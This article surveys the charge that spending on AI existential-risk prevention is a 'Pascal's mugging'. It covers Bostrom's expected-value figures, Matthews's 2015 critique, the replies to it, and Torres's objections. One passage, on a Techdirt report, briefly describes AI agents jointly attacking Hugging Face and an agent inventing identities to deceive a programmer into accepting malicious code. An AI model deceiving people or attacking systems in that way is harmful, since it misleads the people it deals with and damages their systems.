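# Critics of Effective Altruism Who Call AI Risk Spending a Pascal's Mugging

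## Pascal's mugging and the arithmetic of existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, and its best-known early advice was to give to cheap, well-tested health programmes such as malaria nets. Part of the movement has since turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Many donors to this cause accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and many rank artificial intelligence among the most likely causes of an existential catastrophe. Some critics object that the case for giving money to prevent an AI catastrophe relies on the reasoning of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous but finite payoff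 forces a careful reasoner into an absurd choice.

The reasoning relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can pay for operations that will certainly save 10 people, or for a vaccine project that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The operations have an expected value of 10 lives, and the vaccine project has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000, or 20 lives. Someone who goes by expected value funds the vaccine project, knowing that it will probably fail. That choice may be bold, but few people would call it mad. The reasoning becomes harder to accept when the probability keeps falling and the payoff keeps growing to make up for it.

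### The mugger's offer

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on AI risk. Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, about 7.6 trillion. With three, one fewer than in the stranger's threat, the number is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

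Yudkowsky worried about how easily anyone can name such a number. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis falls with the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program describes 3^^^^3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A machine that multiplied the two literally would let the stranger's threat override all its other goals. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. One reader objected that refusing might just as easily save the victims as kill them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance would dictate, and that with numbers this large, even a slight imbalance is enough for the threat to dominate the calculation.

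The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents the next day, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal puts the chance of the man keeping his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his wallet holds 10 livres, and that he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100 because he doubts the man has that much money. The probability drops as the promise grows, so the bargain stays bad.

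The mugger then stops offering money and says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, and he is not risk-averse. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he has them and will also keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal fixes this probability before hearing the number, the mugger can make the deal favorable by promising enough days. If the wallet is worth one happy day, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which at those odds is worth 100 happy days. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 happy days.

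Pascal's wager, the real Pascal's argument for belief in God, resembles the mugging but relies on an infinite reward, which outweighs any finite loss. Yudkowsky thought the wager easy to answer. There are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if each offers an infinite reward, the rewards are equal and arguably cancel. Finite rewards don't cancel as easily, because one can be larger than another. When Bostrom's Pascal tries to escape by admitting doubts about infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

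### Bostrom's calculation

Four years after the dialogue, Bostrom published *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which contains the passage that critics of longtermism, including Émile P. Torres, quote most. Bostrom first counts only lives on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10^16 human lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth 10^8 lives, or 100 million.

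Bostrom then included minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, and estimated 10^54 subjective life-years of emulated human brains. He also gave this as 10^52 lives, which works out to about a century per life. He allowed the estimate "a mere 1 per cent chance of being correct" and calculated that reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

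The multiplication is short enough to do in full:

- The expected future population is 0.01 × 10^52, or 10^50 lives.
- The reduction in risk is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20.
- The product, 0.01 × 10^52 × 10^-20, is 10^30 lives.

A hundred billion times a billion, however, is only 10^20, which is ten billion times smaller than Bostrom's premises imply. A reader pointed out the mismatch on the movement's online forum, in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another reader who redid the calculation also got 10^30. The error does not weaken the critics' objection, since the correct figure is even larger.

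Bostrom's argument does resemble the mugging. Multiplying the 1 per cent by the 10^-20 gives a 10^-22 chance of the payoff, which is a million times smaller than the odds Pascal gave the mugger. Bostrom knew this. He wrote that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk beats saving a billion lives, and a footnote there lists extremely small chances among the unresolved problems and cites his own dialogue. Kacper Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, also notes that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse the conclusion. Still, the caveat is limited, because Bostrom went on to say that considerations of this kind should make existential risk a dominant concern for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

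### Which number is tiny?

Bostrom chose 10^-20 to show how small a reduction in existential risk could be and still have the higher expected value. It is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or of what any actual donation achieves. In the same paper, he reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he added that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

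A critic can aim the charge of Pascal's mugging at any of three quantities. The chance of catastrophe is the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. The marginal chance is the probability that a particular donation or career prevents it. The size of the payoff is the number of lives, or whatever else has value, that would be saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and that one donation has a marginal chance of 1 in 100 billion. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the donation saves 0.08 of a life in expectation. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives on Earth count too, it saves 100,000. A 10 per cent danger is far too likely to make this a Pascal's mugging, but the donation is very unlikely to prevent the catastrophe, and whether it looks worthwhile depends almost entirely on the size of the payoff.

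A critic who thinks an AI catastrophe is science fiction is disputing the probability of catastrophe, which is a disagreement about AI to which the mugging analogy adds little. Defenders who reply that the probability is not tiny answer this critic, but not one who accepts the danger and doubts that a single donor can do much about it. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) illustrates this second doubt with a stranger in a pub who tries to talk a descendant of Pascal into buying him a pint. The stranger needs no magic, only plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, infinitesimal probability that an everyday action will affect it. David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* disputes the size of the payoff, arguing that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated and giving Bostrom's 10^16 calculation as one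 example.

People often conflate these complaints, so the term "Pascal's mugging" is now used more loosely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, already criticized a "bastardized version" of Pascal's mugging that covered any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes. Under that definition, wearing a seat belt on a short drive might qualify. The original puzzle requires a probability so small that sensible people would ordinarily ignore it, and a payoff that can grow without limit to compensate.

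### Why the mugging is a puzzle and not a refutation

Pascal loses his wallet because he accepts three assumptions: that value has no upper limit, that the option with the highest expected value is best, and that the mugger's promise has some fixed probability of being kept, however large it gets. Rejecting any one of them would let him keep his wallet. Philosophers disagree about which to reject, or whether to reject any. Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023), for instance, propose a "many muggers" solution in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* that leaves classical decision theory intact. To refute expected value, a critic would need a rule that rejects the mugger's offer and also gives sensible answers in other cases, and such a rule is hard to find.

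Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then offers further swaps, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap seems worth taking. But after 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

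Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless ranking, which other philosophers call fanatical, the whole series is acceptable, and any certain finite good, however great, ranks below any chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite good. Under a timid ranking, a vastly larger payoff at some point ranks below a smaller one because its probability is minutely lower. Under a non-transitive ranking, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value with no ceiling on value is reckless, and the mugger exploits this recklessness.

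The obvious timid rule is to ignore any probability below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. This simple version fails because a gift of ten happy years could play out in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and following the rule would then mean ignoring the gift altogether. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by neglecting only the extreme best and worst ends of a gamble, except to break ties. Their 2020 draft of the same paper gives examples of the problems that remain. A chance of improving 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold counts as no better than a chance of improving one life that is just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize still beats any certain good, so a slightly more persuasive mugger would still succeed.

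A ceiling on value also has odd results. If enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world may already be close to the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good, so anyone who pays the mugger must also accept the logic of Pascal's wager. They find all the options deeply unpalatable and call the result a paradox.

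Kowalczyk goes further and argues for fanaticism where lives are at stake. In his example, a rescue boat can go either to an island with one person, which it is certain to reach, or to an island with four people, which it has a 1 in 3 chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is where. Going to the first island gives each person a 1 in 5 chance of rescue, and going to the second gives each a 4 in 15 chance, which is higher. The riskier trip is therefore better for everyone, and since it should not matter who is on which island, it is also better when it is known who is where. The same argument works for any probability, however small, if the second island has enough people.

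Yet Kowalczyk also explains why a donor might accept all this and still distrust a particular appeal. If a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, the donation saves 1.25 lives in expectation, which is better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's figure could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anywhere between 0.25 and 2.25 lives, and the donor cannot tell which option is better. For AI charities, this seems only to sharpen the old worry that nobody can measure how much one more donation changes the odds with anything near that precision.

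Hayden Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of humanity's future may not exist. His model is the Pasadena game, a gamble in which gains and losses alternate and grow as they become less likely. Multiplied by their probabilities, they form the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, whose total depends on the order in which the terms are added. Since no order is more correct than another, the game has no expected value.

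Wilkinson thinks the real future could behave in much the same way. Civilisation might spread into clusters too far apart for any one disaster to reach them all, with new clusters appearing at least as fast as old ones die. Life in them might be good or bad on average. In his model, the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad futures then fall off too slowly for the expected-value sum to converge. If lives count equally whenever they occur and their value adds up, giving this model any probability above zero means that expected value alone can't rank any option above another, even in a choice between breakfast cereals.

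One way to avoid the problem is to become sensitive to risk and give extreme outcomes less weight. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value with Invariant Value Theory, which trims equal amounts of probability from the best and worst ends of a gamble, calculates the expected value of what remains, and then lets the trimmed amounts shrink towards zero. An adapted version can compare efforts to reduce extinction risk with help for people alive today. But it has an implication that Wilkinson finds surprising. If the future leans towards good, any increase in the odds of reaching it, however slight, outweighs any finite benefit in the present. He calls the practical lesson only suggestive, because the right model of the future may be less extreme than his, or so much more extreme that even the extended theory cannot handle it. But if his model holds, Bostrom's 10^30 is either undefined or far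 too small.

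## Dylan Matthews's 2015 charge and the reply that the chance is not tiny

Bostrom's calculation reached a general audience in August 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews attacked it on the news site Vox. His article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), reported on Effective Altruism Global, a conference the movement held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Matthews met people there who thought preventing an AI catastrophe mattered far more than any other humanitarian work and called world poverty a "rounding error".

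Matthews set out effective altruists' arithmetic in a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted. About 108 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. With Bostrom's 10^52 possible future lives, that share is smaller still. When Matthews raised doubts, the usual answer was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because so many future people are at stake. The blogger Matt Ball was still quoting that exchange in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

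Matthews objected first that this logic could defend almost anything, including paying a wizard who asks for money to save humanity from extinction. He called this "Pascal's mugging" and credited the idea to Bostrom. His second objection was that people had made up the probabilities. A $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky founded, might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17 or by 10^-65. Multiplied by 10^52 lives, the first figure gives 10^35 lives saved and the second gives a ten-trillionth of one life. The case for donating depends on which figure is closer to the truth, and Matthews did not believe that anyone understood AI well enough to tell.

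Matthews understated Bostrom's figure in one place. Bostrom's figure was a hundred billion *times* a billion lives, but Matthews paraphrased it as 100 billion *more* lives than preventing the genocide of a billion people would save.

Matthews's article also made complaints unrelated to tiny probabilities. He suspected that AI safety research might speed up the technology its supporters feared, and he thought the movement's make-up was distorting its priorities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised only the latter complaint, that a movement dominated by white men from the tech industry was shifting its focus from poverty towards an AI apocalypse.

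Matthews criticized effective altruism from within. The blogger Scott Alexander, who answered him in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), placed him "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent" and praised his reporting on animal rights, one of the causes Matthews feared existential risk would crowd out. The next year Matthews gave a kidney to a stranger. According to YesPress' *Dylan Matthews*, he left Vox in 2025 and now manages the Abundance and Growth Fund, worth more than $120 million, at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The job is near the centre of the movement but not in AI safety, and it is unclear whether he has changed his mind about AI risk.

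### Later uses of Pascal's name

Other journalists have used the comparison more loosely. The writer Cory Doctorow published *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026) on his site Pluralistic after sharing a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio had insisted that it was irresponsible not to take precautions when there was even a mere possibility that superhuman AI would do terrible things. Doctorow thought this was Pascal's wager, and asked how anyone would know when they had lost the bet. People had already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI without getting a superhuman mind, and the head of OpenAI was talking about spending another $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

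It's a fair question to put to investors, but they spent that money on building AI, and Bengio was asking for protection from it. Doctorow does not mention donations to AI safety. He also says he doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence, so his real disagreement with Bengio is about the chance of catastrophe. He proposes building open, auditable public software now to rein in corporations, and offers to help fight the "evil god" afterwards if it still looms.

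Techdirt makes the comparison mostly as a joke. The site gives its stories mock departments, and in September 2026 it filed *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* under "Pascal's-AI-wager". The reporter, Glyn Moody, objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person, but he does not dismiss the danger. He describes how 700 AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In a British government test, an agent invented several identities to talk a real programmer into accepting malicious code. Whatever these incidents imply about extinction, they are better evidence than the mugger in Pascal's mugging offers, which is only his word.

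### The replies of 2015

Ryan Carey replied within days in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), pointing out that Yudkowsky had posed the mugging as an unsolved puzzle and that MIRI had disowned such reasoning years earlier. Both points are correct, but they don't quite answer Matthews, who had attributed the reasoning to people at the conference, not to MIRI. A commenter who had been there reported hearing it too. Someone conceded in another comment that if the argument was annoying people even at Effective Altruism Global, its users should probably drop it.

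Carey then argued that Matthews had confused being unsure of a probability with being sure it was tiny. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a tool. Carey wrote that someone who doesn't know the answers should guess somewhere nearer 50 per cent than 10^-50. This argument works well for the chance of catastrophe but less well for the effect of a $1,000 gift, which could be minute even if every one of those questions were a coin toss. The commenter made roughly this point in Matthews's defence, saying that no such gift plausibly has a 25 per cent chance of saving the world, but that the lowest reasonable figure is much harder to determine.

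Carey's better argument came from Robert Wiblin, who had spoken at the conference. Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether campaigning is worthwhile, but he had never heard anyone reject it just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. That December, in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, Wiblin (2015) added that most people who work on AI safety consider their chance of affecting the outcome "entirely macroscopic", like the chance that one more researcher brings forward a cure for malaria. This is a useful report of what they believe, but not evidence that they are right.

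Alexander objected to how small Matthews's probabilities were. He read the smaller one as 10^-66 (Matthews's own multiplication makes it 10^-65) and invented a story to illustrate it. A tornado carries off a researcher who is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, a newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied for president, and his ticket wins the Powerball lottery for the second week running. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10^-65. Anyone who gives a donation a 10^-66 chance of working therefore thinks its success is ten times less likely than this whole sequence of events.

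He also defended using made-up numbers when any believable guess would give the same answer. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that each year a doctor saves about four years of healthy life by treating patients, and could save 300 by giving away a tenth of a $150,000 salary. Even if the first figure were 50 times too low, the donation would still save more.

But the joke answers only Matthews's figure of 10^-65, not his figure of 10^-17. At 10^-17, a $1,000 gift has an enormous expected payoff if Bostrom's 10^52 future lives count, but it saves less than a ten-millionth of a life on average if only people now alive count. Alexander said that the AI risk movement neither depends on Pascalian arguments nor uses them very often, yet his own defence of the donation relies on the size of the payoff. He admitted he was uneasy. Less than a third of his giving went to existential risk,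 and he called this a "sanity-preserving exception" that he couldn't justify.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

A decade later, defenders could quote much larger numbers. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct within the next ten years. Their answers included 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody said the chance was 1 in a sextillion but the size of the future made the work worthwhile anyway. Brennan's own guess is about 1 per cent, roughly the share of people with red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

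Brennan had asked about the danger, however, not about each person's chance of averting it. A reader who works in AI safety commented that a typical person's influence on the risk might be vanishingly small even if the risk is not.

Public estimates from 2026 vary widely. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Fortune (2026) collected several more estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI, says 10 to 20 per cent within three decades. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25 per cent chance of things going "really,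 really badly", which need not mean extinction. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the chance is "not zero".

At the low end, *AI might kill everyone* puts the chance of doom at a few per cent, and a commenter there puts the chance of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. The commenter starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any decade, and then goes lower. That starting figure doesn't account for AI, which no other mammal has built.

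None of these figures is a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer them are giving "their gut feeling". It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Brennan points to a selection effect: people convinced that AI will kill everyone tend to take jobs trying to stop it, so a survey of the field over-represents them. Still, anyone who calls the chance of catastrophe Pascalian has to believe that nearly everyone who gave these figures is wrong by a factor of thousands or more.

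A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Brennan's post argued that the tiny probability in the case for longtermism is the probability of a future with septillions of people in it, and that a high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely. That is true, but a single 50 per cent risk of extinction only halves the odds, which hardly matters when the payoff is 10^52 lives. Recurring risk matters much more, because a species that faces a 50 per cent risk every century has about a one in a million chance of surviving for 20 centuries.

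### Thornley's coin

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, thinks both sides have been arguing about the wrong probability. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and that a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. That gives you no reason to pay, because your decision should depend on the chance that handing over your wallet changes the result, and a high chance of hell doesn't make that more likely.

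The defender therefore needs a marginal chance that isn't minute, and Thornley believes there is one. He says the situation is "really up-in-the-air" and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence them indirectly. This is the weakest part of his case. Most people are probably only a few acquaintances away from somebody powerful, whatever they want to change, and few of them change much. Those connections do make the chance bigger than the stranger's "1 in a bajillion", but a chance can be bigger than that and still be minute.

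One commenter thought cancer research was a poor comparison because it produces real breakthroughs every year, while people in AI safety find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they have. Another noted that Thornley's stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas AI safety work can backfire. This commenter wrote that most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but disagree about which ones. Someone replied, agreeing that the calculation must also include the chance of causing doom.

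### What a billion dollars might buy

Suppose, using invented figures, that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.9, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive.

- The money saves 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives in expectation.
- Each of those lives costs $1 billion ÷ 8 million, or $125.
- A $5,000 gift is 1/200,000 of the money. Its share of the 1 in 1,000 reduction is a 1 in 200 million chance of being decisive, which is worth 40 lives in expectation.

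By the usual estimates, $5,000 given to a good malaria charity saves about one life. The AI donation looks 40 times better, even counting only people alive today. Unlike the mugger's promise, its payoff is limited to 8 billion lives.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does the same multiplication in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, while explaining why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute that recruits mathematicians to AI safety. He writes that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He means percentage points, since a 0.1 per cent cut in a 10 per cent risk would save only a tenth as many. Gowers gives no cost, and his sum covers the efforts of a whole profession, not one donor. The sum is also conditional on achieving that reduction, and he says he doesn't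 know how worried to be.

That "if" carries most of the weight in the invented example too. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Cost per expected life | Chance that $5,000 is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $125 | 1 in 200 million |
| It has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by as much | $625 | 1 in 1 billion (net) |
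| It cuts the risk by 0.0025 points | $5,000 | 1 in 8 billion |
| The whole risk is 1 in 10 million, and the money removes all of it | $1.25 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

The last row shows why the chance of catastrophe still matters after Thornley's argument. A donation can't remove more risk than there is, so it needs a big danger to be a good one, though a big danger isn't enough. The second row shows how much the chance of backfiring lowers the donation's value. If harm were as likely as help, the donation would be worth nothing. All four rows also rest on the assumption that each dollar does as much as the next, but the best projects may already be funded by the time a late donor arrives.

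Counting a moderate number of future people changes the result less than one might expect. Carey noted that a dozen future generations, each counting for a tenth as much as the present one, would together outweigh everyone now alive. If each generation has 8 billion people, including them lowers the $125 to about $57. Only totals like Bostrom's can justify the donation at almost any odds, and Matthews's first objection applies again to those totals.

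### How small is too small?

No agreed line separates a long shot from a Pascal's mugging. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* describes the standard defence as contrasting chances of around 1 per cent, where expected value works fine, with chances like 1/3^^^3, where it breaks down. Most individual donations fall in the very wide gap between the two. Brennan thinks people can reason tolerably about 1 in 10,000 but start to get confused at around 1 in a billion. By that standard, the $5,000 gift in the first row just passes. It is 20 times less likely to be decisive than Wiblin's least influential campaign volunteer.

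With a fixed line, though, the verdict depends on how many people share a donation. If the same $5,000 came from ten donors, each one's chance would fall to 1 in 2 billion, on the wrong side of Brennan's line, although together they would achieve what the single donor did. If all the donors behind the billion dollars refused because their own chances were too small, they would jointly turn down a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone. Voters would be in the same position. It seems more sensible to ask whether the whole effort has an ordinary chance of working. Safety research and a presidential campaign both might. The mugger fails this test because a million people handing over their wallets would not make his magic any more believable.

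The philosopher Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) also starts from the scale of humanity. Chappell often can't tell whether other philosophers who confidently dismiss AI risk think the danger is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. He argues that urgent investigation and precautions are warranted if there is even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. This is a strong case for somebody to act. Governments can act on it without knowing how much one more donation would reduce the risk, but a donor needs to know that. If the billion dollars cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points instead of 0.1, each expected life saved costs $12,500, and for someone who counts only the people now alive, malaria nets are the better buy.

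## Émile Torres's essays and the TESCREAL paper

The philosopher Émile P. Torres used to be a longtermist and spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2021, writing as Phil Torres, they published two essays against the movement, "The Dangerous Ideas of 'Longtermism' and 'Existential Risk'" in Current Affairs in July and "Against Longtermism" in Aeon in October. Both essays attack the kind of arithmetic Bostrom used. Torres worries mainly that people could use it to excuse neglecting the poor, or something much worse, and less that donors will waste money on a long shot.

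One example in the July essay is a choice between lifting 1 billion living people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10^23 people who might live if humanity spread through the nearby galaxies. That share comes to 10 billion people, so a longtermist who counts everyone equally would choose to benefit them. The percentage is a share of the future population, not a probability, and Torres would object just as strongly if the benefit were certain.

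Another example does involve a tiny chance. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill calculated that if 10^14 lives are to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that makes those future lives very slightly more likely. On these figures the buttons are equally good, so Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin.

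Torres also reports their estimate that each $100 spent on making superintelligent AI safe does as much good as saving a trillion lives, assuming 10^24 people could live in the future. This resembles the mugger's offer. Dividing a trillion by 10^24 gives a 1 in a trillion chance of success per $100. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, $100 still saves 0.008 of a life, or one life for every $12,500. Malaria nets save a life for about $5,000, which makes them only about 2.5 times as cost-effective. Nearly all of the trillion lives come from the assumed size of the future, which Torres rejects.

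### A nuclear attack on Germany

In Aeon, Torres borrowed a harsher case from *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In it, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

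If Earth's future holds 10^16 lives, as Bostrom estimates, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves 10 billion lives in expectation, while the nuclear attack would kill about 83 million Germans. If only people now alive count, removing the risk saves 8,000. The attack starts to look worthwhile only if the future holds more than about 83 trillion lives. Even that assumes a nuclear war would create no new risks, when it surely would.

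Torres called this kind of reasoning "fanaticism", a term from decision theory. But one in a million is far higher than the odds in Bostrom's dialogue, and the example is horrifying because of the killing. A rule against massacring innocent people would stop the president but still let a donor pay for AI safety research.

Matthews, by contrast, distrusted the numbers. Proof that a $1,000 gift really had a 10^-17 chance of averting extinction would have answered his complaint about invented probabilities. Torres would object even if the odds were known exactly, because Torres's complaint concerns what people may do to the living for the sake of the unborn. Matthews comes closest to this complaint when he says the logic could defend almost anything, though the wizard in his example asks only for money.

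### Torres's own estimate, and people who are never born

Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran, answered both essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea*, which reprints much of Balwit's text with comments in between. In one comment, Torres puts the chance of human extinction at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent a century, up from almost nothing two centuries ago and still rising. The figure covers every cause, not just AI, but anyone who believes it must think that people working on extinction are addressing a real danger.

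Torres's disagreement is about who loses if humanity ends. They describe "Jack", who could have been born two decades ago but wasn't. Jack isn't suffering, because he doesn't exist, and Torres places the death of a best friend in "an entirely different universe" from Jack's never being born. They also imagine Joey, who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy, who invents something that will prevent a million births in 1,000 years. If only total happiness matters, Joey and Suzy do equal harm. Torres thinks it might be permissible to torture Joey to stop him, but that it would never be permissible to torture Suzy.

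Many people will share that intuition, but it doesn't remove the case for preventing extinction. A 15 to 25 per cent chance of losing 8 billion living people is 1.2 to 2 billion expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Torres's view does remove the multiplication by 10^16 or 10^52 future lives, so AI safety and malaria nets would have to be compared by how much each is expected to help people alive today.

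Some physicists have speculated that our descendants might escape the death of this universe by tunnelling into another, perhaps repeatedly, in which case the number of future people could be infinite. Torres therefore argues in the rejoinder that longtermists face Pascal's wager, not a mugging, and should use infinity in their calculations instead of 10^45 or 10^58.

This has some merit, because Beckstead and Thomas showed that the logic of the mugging leads to the wager. But infinite value doesn't favor AI safety in particular. A malaria net might save the child who grows up to make the tunnelling possible, so the net would also have infinite expected value, and the calculation could no longer rank charities. Torres wrote that nobody seemed to be addressing the problem, which was unfair, because philosophers including Bostrom had been writing about infinite value for years.

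### Cut qualifiers and a shared number

Balwit's main complaint was that Torres quoted Bostrom selectively. Torres quoted Bostrom's statement that "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be reducing existential risk, but cut the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit says Bostrom isn't a utilitarian of any kind. Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but left out the next line, where he says that perhaps we should simply view both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

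Torres answered that they were criticising the view, not the man, and that the missing qualifier helps their case because it shows how heavily this kind of longtermism depends on utilitarianism. They also said that the phrase "unimaginably bad" hardly matters in Bostrom's writing, whereas "existential risk" matters a great deal. An argument can be dangerous even if its author is only exploring it, but readers of the essay had no way of knowing that he was.

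The same thing happened to the passage that matters most for the charge of Pascal's mugging. In Current Affairs, Torres wrote that Bostrom argues even the tiniest reductions in existential risk are worth billions of living people, but left out the caveats Bostrom had attached. Torres also turned Bostrom's 10^54 years of life into 10^54 conscious beings, about a hundred times too many.

Balwit also objected that Torres read philosophy papers as if they were instructions for everyday life. Torres replied that existential risk research has an activist side, that it had influenced some of the most powerful people in the world, and that donors had committed $46.1 billion to effective altruism. That is a good answer, because donors don't usually give billions of dollars to put philosophers' thought experiments into practice.

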